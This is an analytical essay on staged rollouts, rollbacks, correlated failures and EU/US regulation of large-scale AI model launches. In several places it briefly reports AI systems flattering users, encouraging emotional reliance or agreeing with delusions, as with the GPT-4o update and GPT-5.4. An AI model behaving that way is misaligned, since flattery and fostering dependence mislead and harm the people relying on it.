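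A rollback also does not remove copies of the model's answers. People paste them into websites, homework and forum posts, where search engines can find them and feed them to the next model. Something similar may have happened with Google's advice to put glue on pizza, which reappeared in June 2024 with a press article as its source. Google can at least rank such pages lower, because it also runs the search engine.

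### Harms that build up slowly

Some harms come from months of use rather than one bad answer. A person might withdraw from friends in favor of a chatbot, or become surer of a delusion because the model keeps agreeing with it. Once someone notices, restoring the old model removes the cause, but the person may remain isolated or deluded. For someone who has come to rely on the model's company, losing it may also be painful. This is a reason to catch such faults before many people become attached to the model.

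A gradual launch over a few days could reveal part of the problem. On a very large service, a 1% trial could detect within minutes a rise in answers that encourage emotional reliance, like the one with GPT-5.4. This measures what the model writes, but its effects on people take longer to appear.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 users shows signs of serious distress at any given time, and ten weeks with a new model raises that to 1.1 in 1,000. After ten weeks, a company would need about 1.65 million people in each group, one with the new model and one with the old, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A service with a billion users could easily manage that. But if the effect builds up evenly, only one thirty-fifth of it will have appeared after two days. Detecting a difference that small would take about 1.9 billion people in each group, more than the service has.

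Without a comparison group, a count of distressed users doesn't show that the chatbot caused their distress. Someone in a crisis may turn to a chatbot because it is free and available at 3 AM. In a huge audience, even a rare condition affects a large number of people, and many of them would have been ill without the chatbot.

A company could make the comparison without holding everyone back for ten weeks by launching the new model widely and keeping a randomly chosen 0.2% of users on the old one. On a service with a billion users, that is two million people. This would be cheap and would do little harm if the new model turned out to be better. But the company would have to keep the old model running and look for signs of distress in private conversations, which some users would reasonably dislike.

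It would also protect very few people. The company would learn of the harm only after 99.8% of its users had spent ten weeks with the new model. In this example, about 100,000 more people than usual would be in distress by then, and even an instant rollback would come too late to prevent it.

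## Can a central update cause failure everywhere at once?

A central update can cause failure everywhere at once, and several have done so in ordinary software. On December 5, 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, sent out a change to protect customers from a security flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The change took down 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). Because the flaw was urgent, the engineers used a very fast channel, which spread their mistake within seconds.

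AI companies repair models through similar channels. The most detailed accounts of what can go wrong describe three larger failures that did not involve chatbots.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that watches computers for signs of an attack. New versions go first to CrowdStrike's staff, then early adopters, then everyone, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also sends out small data files that describe new kinds of attack to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), these files did not go through the same stages. They were released faster because a slow release leaves some customers unprotected against a new attack.

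At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file, and Windows computers began to crash. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later. The fault affected computers that ran version 7.11 or later of its Falcon software and received the file during that time, including those of customers who had deliberately stayed a version or two behind.

The file required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) dates the mismatch to February. Nobody had noticed it because the test files accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon never looked for one. Four earlier files had worked in real use for the same reason, and CrowdStrike had treated their success as a reason to trust the next release.

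Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed. Many could not run long enough to download a corrected file, so people had to repair them by hand. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by July 29, ten days later.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

On May 29, 2025, Google added code to the system that checks whether each request to its cloud services is allowed. Google released the code region by region, but this didn't test the faulty part, which would run only after a certain kind of policy change that nobody made during the rollout.

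Two weeks later, a policy change with some blank fields went into the system's database, which copied it to every region within seconds. In each region, the new code crashed on the blank fields, restarted and crashed again. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from a customer whose online checkout had failed, reprints Google's full account. Google (2025) listed Gmail, Drive, Meet and the Gemini API among the affected products.

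Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes, found the cause within ten, and had switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40. Most regions recovered within two hours. One large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes because so many programs restarted at once that they overloaded a shared database. Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because the outage had also taken down its status page.

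### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to judge whether a website visitor is a person or a bot. The model depends on a data file that Cloudflare rebuilds every few minutes and sends to its whole network, because bot operators change tactics quickly. On November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. The file grew past a size limit, and the software that routes traffic crashed.

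Failures began at 11:20 UTC, according to Cloudflare (2025). Engineers had a good file in place at 14:30, and everything was working by 17:06. ThousandEyes (2025), an internet monitoring service, reported that the outage affected X, OpenAI and Anthropic, among many others.

A gradual release made this fault harder to diagnose. The permission change was reaching the database one part at a time, so each new file could be good or bad depending on which part had produced it. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers at first suspected an attack. Cloudflare's own security systems then kept some staff from the tools they needed for the repair. An AI company that relies on its own model to grade answers or write code could have a similar problem if that model failed.

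### Gradual for programs, instant for data

| Failure | What the company released gradually | What went everywhere at once | Time to withdraw the fault | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | New versions of Falcon | Data file describing attacks | 78 minutes | About 99% within 10 days |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | New code for checking requests | Policy data with blank fields | 40 minutes | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes |
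| Cloudflare, November 2025 | New versions of its software | Data file for the bot detector | About 3 hours | Nearly 6 hours |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | New versions of its software | Setting in a security tool | About 25 minutes | About 25 minutes |

A data file changes what a program does, sometimes by making it run code that has never run before, yet all three companies treated programs as risky and data as fairly safe. Cloudflare tried new software on its own employees and then on a growing share of customers, starting with non-paying ones, and could reverse a bad release automatically. But a change of settings reached 90% of its servers within seconds.

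Each company then promised to release data gradually as well. By spring 2026, Cloudflare was doing this for most internal changes, and its servers kept the last working file if they could not read a new one.

### Do prompts and safety filters get the same exemption?

A system prompt is a kind of data file, and so are a safety filter's settings. Both change how a model behaves without changing the model, and a company can replace either one on every server at once.

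In one well-documented case, a configuration change on February 27, 2026, disrupted the safety-filtering service that all Gemini models share, according to Google Cloud (2026). Business customers in US regions and on Google's global service got error messages instead of answers. Automatic monitoring raised an alert after 17 minutes, and Google rolled the change back, restoring service just under two hours after the disruption began. Every available version was affected, from Gemini 2.0 to 3.0, so staying on an old model for stability did not protect customers. Google later promised "mandatory validation checkpoints" for its rollouts, which suggests that some changes could previously skip such checks.

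Those customers were at least not getting unfiltered answers. After the June 2025 outage, Google had said it would make its request-checking system "fail open", meaning that requests go through if the check breaks. That is sensible for enforcing usage limits, but more dangerous for a safety filter. If a filter failed open, the service would keep running normally while giving people answers the filter should have blocked, and the company might take much longer to notice.

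There is less evidence about how companies release changes to prompts. xAI's faulty update to Grok's instructions in July 2025 was live for 16 hours, but this doesn't show how xAI normally releases such changes. Large companies probably sometimes test a new prompt on part of their traffic first, though outsiders can't check.

A bad prompt, like a bad model, can produce harmful answers without causing a crash, so releasing prompts gradually helps only if the company grades the answers and doesn't just count errors.

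The largest systems will probably need gradual configuration releases, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. It also argues that these releases take a lot of work, slow down every deployment and make little sense for smaller companies. Those are reasonable objections to staging every change, but they have less force for a default model with a billion users.

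Urgent repairs are a harder problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service gives a billion answers a day and a fault spoils one in 100,000, or about 400 an hour. Trying the repair on 1% of traffic for an hour would leave the fault in place for the other 99%, letting through about 400 more bad answers than an immediate full release. But suppose the repair has its own fault, which spoils one answer in 100 and takes an hour to detect. A full release would then produce about 400,000 bad answers, and the trial only about 4,000. If all bad answers are equally harmful, the trial is worthwhile when the repair has more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having such a fault. If bad answers from the original fault are 100 times as harmful as those from the repair, the threshold rises to about 1 in 10, and a competent team could reasonably skip the trial.

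### One shared model or ten

People are also better protected against a simultaneous failure if they don't all depend on the same model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if everyone has planted the same crop.

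Suppose each model has a 5% chance per year of a fault that affects all its users. The table compares one model that everyone uses with ten independent models that have equal audiences.

| | One shared model | Ten independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of people affected | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that somebody is affected | 5% | 40% |
| Chance that at least half of people are affected | 5% | About 1 in 16,000 |
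| Chance that everybody is affected | 5% | About 1 in 10 trillion |

Having ten models makes failures more frequent but much smaller, without reducing the expected number of people affected. Smaller failures are an advantage when people can switch to a model that still works, or when simultaneous failures do more damage than separate ones, as when many hospitals lose their computers on the same morning. For harms that add up, such as people reading a wrong date, the total is the same on average.

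Kleinberg and Raghavan's main result is that a shared algorithm can lead to worse decisions overall without any sudden failure, even if it is more accurate than each decision-maker's own judgment. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

In an example with invented numbers, two firms are hiring, and one candidate among many is outstanding. Each firm's own judgment ranks that person first 60% of the time, and the two firms' mistakes almost never coincide. A shared algorithm ranks the person first 70% of the time and second 10% of the time. One of the firms hires the best candidate 80% of the time if both use the algorithm, and 84% of the time if both use their own judgment, because the second firm often hires the person the first one missed. Yet neither firm has a reason to drop the algorithm while the other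 keeps it, because its own chance of hiring the best candidate would fall from 40% to 39%.

This result matters for competing employers or lenders that use the same model. It matters much less for most searches, since two people looking up the same train time are not competing. Even in hiring, the loss may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated how large the loss could get in a related model of a job market and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

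An average can hide what happens to particular people. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied outcome homogenization, in which the same person gets a bad result from every system they deal with. Their measure divides the share of people whom all the systems fail by the share expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if three systems each fail 10% of people, and their failures are independent, all three would be expected to fail one person in 1,000. If all three actually fail one in 100, the ratio is 10.

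Bommasani and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data were reliably more likely to fail the same people, a pattern they call outcome homogenization. Building systems on the same underlying model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. A chatbot user would see something similar if they asked another chatbot for a second opinion and got the same mistake.

### How independent are competing models?

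The figure of 1 in 10 trillion assumes that the ten models fail independently, but competing companies train on much of the same text and use similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

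Some of this similarity may be harmless. Good models mostly miss hard questions, which often have one especially plausible wrong answer. And if the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake. But tests of other kinds of work have also found similar behavior. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak ones from the same company.

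Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. With the language models, about 20% got none. All the firms were filling the same job, though, so some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for it.

It is easy to overstate how much AI models fail together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, where 1 would mean that their errors rose and fell together perfectly. But the study defined an error as the forecast minus what actually happened, so three perfect forecasters who all gave a coin toss a 50% chance would have identical errors.

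Using several models still helps somewhat, but separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson showed this in a 1986 experiment, which *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested the idea with twelve language models and 224 programming problems. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), letting five of the programs vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

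The choice of models matters as well as their number. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models construct their answers. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, groups chosen to differ in this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups chosen at random. Adding copies of the same model helps little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimated that ten forecasting agents built on the same model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

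Suppose that, in the earlier example, one percentage point of each model's 5% risk comes from a cause that would affect all ten models together, such as a flaw in data they all used. The chance that everybody is affected is then about 1%, which is 100 billion times as high as before but still only a fifth of the risk with a single model.

These studies mostly measure what models get wrong on tests, not the effects of a bad update. When OpenAI made GPT-4o too flattering and xAI restored Grok's old instructions, other companies' models did not change. Competition should therefore protect people fairly well against one company's release mistakes, and less well against errors that all the models have learned. Even the protection against one company's mistakes is weaker when competitors share suppliers. Cloudflare's outage hit OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time, although they train their models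 separately.

### Can one operator learn faster?

Defenders of central control can also argue that a single operator has to learn from each failure only once. When Cloudflare changed how it releases configuration, all its customers benefited without doing anything. Ten separate operators might each have to suffer the same failure before fixing its cause.

If the same hidden fault occurs at ten companies in turn, each serving a tenth of the audience, it affects as many people in total as it would at one company serving everyone. Ten companies do better if they learn from one another, because the other nine can learn of the fault after it has affected only a tenth of people, much as in a staged release. A single company does better if its size lets it prevent more faults, for instance by paying for more testing.

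Companies don't always act on such warnings in time. In July 2024, CrowdStrike promised to release its data files in stages. Google had an outage eleven months later and Cloudflare had one sixteen months later, both after bad data had spread worldwide without a staged release. Cloudflare also didn't apply the lesson of its own outage quickly enough to prevent a second one 17 days later.

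## What do laws and commitments require before a mass launch?

The main EU and US laws on AI launches require companies to assess risks and publish reports, but none sets a minimum observation period or limits how many people can get a new model on its first day. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest, because it applies to services with very large audiences and requires a risk assessment before certain launches. But it is unclear whether replacing the model behind an existing feature counts as such a launch.

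### Who has to assess risks before a launch

Article 34 of the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large platforms and search engines to assess "systemic risks" every year. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. The companies must also do an assessment before "deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks.

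A service counts as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. A July report by the European Board for Digital Services (2026), a group of national regulators, listed the services covered up to February. They included Google Search, Bing, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, X and the Apple and Google app stores, but not Siri or the Gemini app. ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox joined in August, bringing the total to 28, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

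Because these duties apply to products, a model with built-in distribution can be subject to them on the day it launches, while a new app must first reach 45 million users. The same model can also be covered in one product but not in another. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), a website for legal scholars, the European Commission may be able to act against X for building Grok into its platform, but not necessarily against Grok itself.

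The duty may not cover Meta AI on WhatsApp either, though that is where people use it most. The Commission designated only WhatsApp's open channels as a very large platform, according to Techzine's *EU Commission targets Meta's blockade of rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp*. People talk to Meta AI in private chats.

No regulator has to approve a launch. The company writes its own assessment, which it must publish and, according to a European Commission Q&A, send to regulators "without undue delay upon completion". In its cases against TikTok and X, the Commission has treated sending the assessment before the launch as part of the duty.

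### TikTok Lite and Meta AI

The European Commission has acted within days on a missing risk assessment. In April 2024, TikTok launched the app TikTok Lite in France and Spain without sending the Commission an assessment of its program that rewarded people for watching videos and inviting friends. On April 17, the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to produce one, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*. TikTok missed the deadline.

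On April 22, the European Commission opened formal proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the TikTok Lite Rewards program. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later. In August, TikTok made a binding promise to withdraw the program from the EU permanently, which closed the case after 105 days, according to the Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024).

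The threat of suspension probably mattered more than the missing paperwork. The program was also easy to give up, since it was new, ran in two countries, and the company could end it without affecting the main app. A company would resist much harder if the Commission tried to suspend the default model in a search engine.

Meta's assistant was treated differently. *Meta rolls out new artificial intelligence functionalities in EU* (Stieffatre) reports that Meta AI became available in 41 European countries on March 24, 2025, in apps including WhatsApp and Instagram. The Commission was still waiting for Meta's risk assessment. *Meta's AI tool still not cleared for use by EU Commission* (Kroet, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who said that "certain aspects" of Meta AI fell under the DSA but did not specify which. Meta replied that it had been "fully transparent" with the Commission and was confident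 that it complied.

*Meta yet to file AI chatbot risk assessment report* (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025) reports that Meta had still not filed the assessment ten weeks after the launch, and that the Commission expected it "shortly". Meta may have done the assessment in time and been slow to submit it, or it may have thought the covered parts of Meta AI did not need one. Either way, the rule did not give regulators a chance to read about the risks before the launch.

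Europeans waited about 18 months longer than Americans for Meta AI, mainly because of a dispute over Meta's use of personal data to train its models. The delay created an unplanned staged release, since people in the US, India and the UK used the assistant first, but their use would have revealed little about its answers in Polish or Greek.

### Grok and the problem of self-assessment

On January 26, 2026, twelve days after X announced broader limits on Grok's image editing, the European Commission opened an investigation. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, and whether X sent a risk report before deploying features with a critical impact (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case was still open on December 3, when Vergnolle (2026) discussed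 what its outcome could mean in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", and that X had to assess it either way.

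In its 2026 risk report, X acknowledges that AI features can make sexual imagery of real people cheaper to produce. But Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that the report mostly treats such images as something people make elsewhere and bring to X.

The DSA does not define "related system", as CREATe, a research center at the University of Glasgow, has noted. It gives "algorithmic systems" as an example, and CREATe thinks generative AI bots obviously count as such. This seems right for a chatbot that answers people inside X, but it is less obvious for Grok's separate app, which can fail in the same way without anyone opening X.

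Independent auditors check the companies' compliance every year and sometimes disagree with them. According to Scott and Jahangir, the auditor FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after Pornhub again refused to check ages across its whole site. An audit can expose a weak assessment, but it doesn't force the company to change anything, and it arrives long after a launch.

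### ChatGPT joins in January 2027

On August 31, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Until then, OpenAI can change ChatGPT's default model without having to do a risk assessment under Article 34.

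ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) rests on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use it to search the web, more than three times the threshold. Many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and does not seem to have separated its functions. They think the chat function could count as a related system. They argue that even if it doesn't, the risk assessment should cover the underlying model, because the model's training and design affect which sources people see.

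If OpenAI had to assess only searches, the law would not cover some of the most serious known faults. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, for example, arose mostly in conversation, where a person could ask it to approve of a reckless decision without needing a web search.

Designation will also help outsiders study the product. Researchers who pass a vetting process can request internal data about systemic risks, and other researchers can collect publicly accessible data. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is already using the vetting process to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites. Vetted researchers could also obtain the dated log of model versions they need to study a swap.

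### Does a model swap count?

Article 34 applies to "functionalities", which ordinarily means things a product can do. When Google moved AI Mode to Gemini 4 Hydrogen, searchers could still ask questions and get answers. Google could also argue that a model that fabricates fewer claims reduces risk. On this reading, Google would have to do only the yearly assessment, not a special one.

There is a reasonable case for the opposite reading. The yearly duty covers algorithmic systems, and it would be strange if a company had to describe such a system once a year but could replace it the next day without a new review. The Commission's investigation of X offers some support. After X announced that it would switch to a Grok-based recommender, the software that chooses which posts people see, the Commission extended an older case to include the effects of the switch, according to SCL's *European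 Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. The switch is similar to a model swap, since the feed stays in place and the system behind it changes. But the extension concerns X's general duty to assess and reduce risks, so it doesn't establish that every swap needs a report beforehand.

Even under a broad reading, the rule would miss some risks, because a company has to predict whether a change is "likely" to have a critical impact. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, so it could have applied the rule in good faith and concluded that no assessment was necessary. The rule works best for risks a company can foresee, such as those of letting anyone edit photographs of real people.

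The yearly assessment cannot fill the gap either. Google changed the default model in AI Overviews in January 2026 and in AI Mode in November. A report written between those dates would describe a product that had changed substantially before most people read it.

### What the AI Act asks

The EU's AI Act regulates the model itself. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act defines partly by reach. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold based on the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of registered end users and whether the model's reach gives it a high impact. The Act presumes a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

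That number is much smaller than the audiences described here, but the people counted are different. A shop that uses a model through an API is a registered business user. Someone who types a question into Google is not, and may not count as a registered end user either if they aren't signed in. The criterion therefore fits distribution through an API better than built-in distribution.

Reach could matter most for small models on phones. A common estimate of the calculations needed for training is

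*C* ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 3 billion parameters, like Apple's smaller on-device model, on 10 trillion tokens (an illustrative figure) would take about 1.8 × 10²³ calculations. That is about one fifty-fifth of the threshold, and running the model on hundreds of millions of phones would not add to the total. To treat the model like one above the threshold, the Commission would have to decide that its impact matched that of a much more capable model.

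Companies with a model in this class have to test it, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail about timing:

- **Before release:** a company gives the EU's AI Office a safety report by the time it puts the model on the market. If it acts in good faith and supplies an interim report, the full one can follow up to 15 business days later.
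- **Later versions:** a company updates the report when a change seriously undermines its earlier reasons for considering the risks acceptable. If the company made the change deliberately, it has to finish the update before releasing it.
- **After release:** a company monitors how the model behaves in use and gives independent evaluators access to it.

The Code also mentions staged access as one possible safeguard, but doesn't require it. For example, a developer could start with vetted users and expand access as monitoring results come in. Google's thirteen-day releases of Argon and Carbon to cyber defenders fit this description well.

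Like the companies' own frontier safety frameworks, the Code concentrates on extreme dangers and does little about everyday errors. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The Commission's guidelines on the Act give one of the few official definitions of a new model. They treat the large initial training run as the start of a model, and later training by the same company as part of the same model. This sensibly avoids a new set of paperwork for every adjustment, but under this definition the flattering version of GPT-4o was not a new model.

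### Control over updates and liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, including free software that a company supplies commercially. People harmed by a defect can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless.

Under the traditional rule, a maker could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. The new directive removes this defense when the maker controls the product's updates and the defect comes from an update or from the lack of one needed for safety. A maker has control if it can supply updates itself or through someone else.

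Under this rule, a company that can roll back or repair a model on its own servers within a day remains responsible for the model's safety for as long as it keeps that ability. It cannot defend against a claim by arguing that the version it launched was safe and that a later prompt change caused the harm. The rule also covers Apple's on-device models, although an owner who ignores an available update might weaken their claim.

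Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for time lost to a wrong answer. Its introductory text also excludes information as such, including the content of digital files. Courts will have to settle whether this exclusion covers a wrong dose in an AI Overview. A company could argue that the dose is information, like a misprint in an e-book, while the injured person could answer that the defect lies in the software that produced it.

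It is also unclear how the starting date applies to a service that changes every week. Claims under the directive normally expire ten years after a product goes on the market, but a substantial modification restarts that period. A court could treat a major model replacement as a substantial modification.

Liability doesn't require a staged release, but it gives companies a financial reason to consider one. If a fault injures one user in a million, a launch to a billion people could produce 1,000 claims, while an initial release to 1% of those people could produce ten. The incentive is weak for harms that people rarely trace back to an AI answer.

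### The American thresholds

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set developers' duties according to computing power and revenue. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a report on a new or substantially modified frontier model before or when they deploy it. The RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows SB 53.

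Neither law has a threshold for the number of users or a rule about how quickly the audience can grow. A company can publish its report and switch a billion people to the model at the same moment and still comply. Computing power is a reasonable guide to whether a model could help someone build a weapon, which was the legislators' main concern, but a poor guide to how many people will see a wrong answer.

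### Could a law require a ramp?

Lawmakers could regulate the pace of a launch directly, for example by requiring services above the DSA's threshold to give a new default model to 1% of users for a day, then 10% for another day, before switching everyone. The average user would get the new model 1.9 days later than with an immediate launch, a short delay compared with the 18 months Europeans waited for Meta AI.

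The EU might not need a new law to require a short, gradual rollout of a default model. Article 35 of the DSA already requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks a company identifies, and the Commission could argue that such a rollout is one of them. Vergnolle similarly questions whether Europe should add rules before it vigorously enforces the ones it has.

Deciding which changes should trigger a rule is harder. A rule for "new models" would not cover updates like GPT-4o's and changes to prompts, which caused many of the known failures. A rule for every change that affects answers would cover them, but large services change constantly. If a company made 20 such changes a day and rolled each one out gradually over two days, 40 would be in progress at any time, and engineers would struggle to tell which one had caused a problem.

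A workable compromise would cover any replacement or retraining of the default model, plus any other change that noticeably alters its answers to a standard set of questions. The company would put those questions to the model before and after each change, and an auditor could check the records. Companies might learn to keep changes just below the limit, so the auditor would have to replace some questions regularly.

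A minimum observation window also needs a unit. Suppose the law required 300,000 graded answers without a serious failure, enough to show with 95% confidence that such failures occur less than once in 100,000 answers. The time needed to produce them in a 1% trial depends on the size of the service:

| Answers a day | Time to produce 300,000 answers in a 1% trial |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 43 minutes |
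| 100 million | 7 hours |
| 10 million | 3 days |
| 1 million | 30 days |

Counting answers would therefore favor the largest companies and give their users almost no time to report slower harms. Counting days treats companies equally but doesn't ensure that anyone looks at the results. Combining the two, with an exemption for small services, would be better than either alone.

Requiring a tested rollback plan would be simpler, because regulators could check it without deciding what counts as a new model. Z.ai says it can restore the previous version within 12 hours. If companies had to be able to do the same, and each batch of servers took half an hour, they would need about 4% spare computing capacity. That capacity would cost money, but it would also be useful in other emergencies. Testing the plan would not show that the old model was safe or that the company would choose to restore it.

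The strongest objection to all these rules is that they could delay repairs and improvements. Lemoine told Tech Policy Press, in *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, that even the existing assessments might slow new features in Europe if companies did not plan for them. A mandatory two-day ramp would do harm if it kept a dangerous answer online for two more days.

An exemption for rollbacks is easy to justify because they restore a version that has already run at full scale. An exemption for new repairs is harder to justify because an urgent repair can cause a failure everywhere, as Cloudflare's did in December 2025. The law could let companies skip the gradual rollout for an urgent repair if they told the regulator within a day what they had changed and why. Some companies would be tempted to call every update a repair, but they would have to make that claim in writing,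 soon enough for engineers and users to contradict it.
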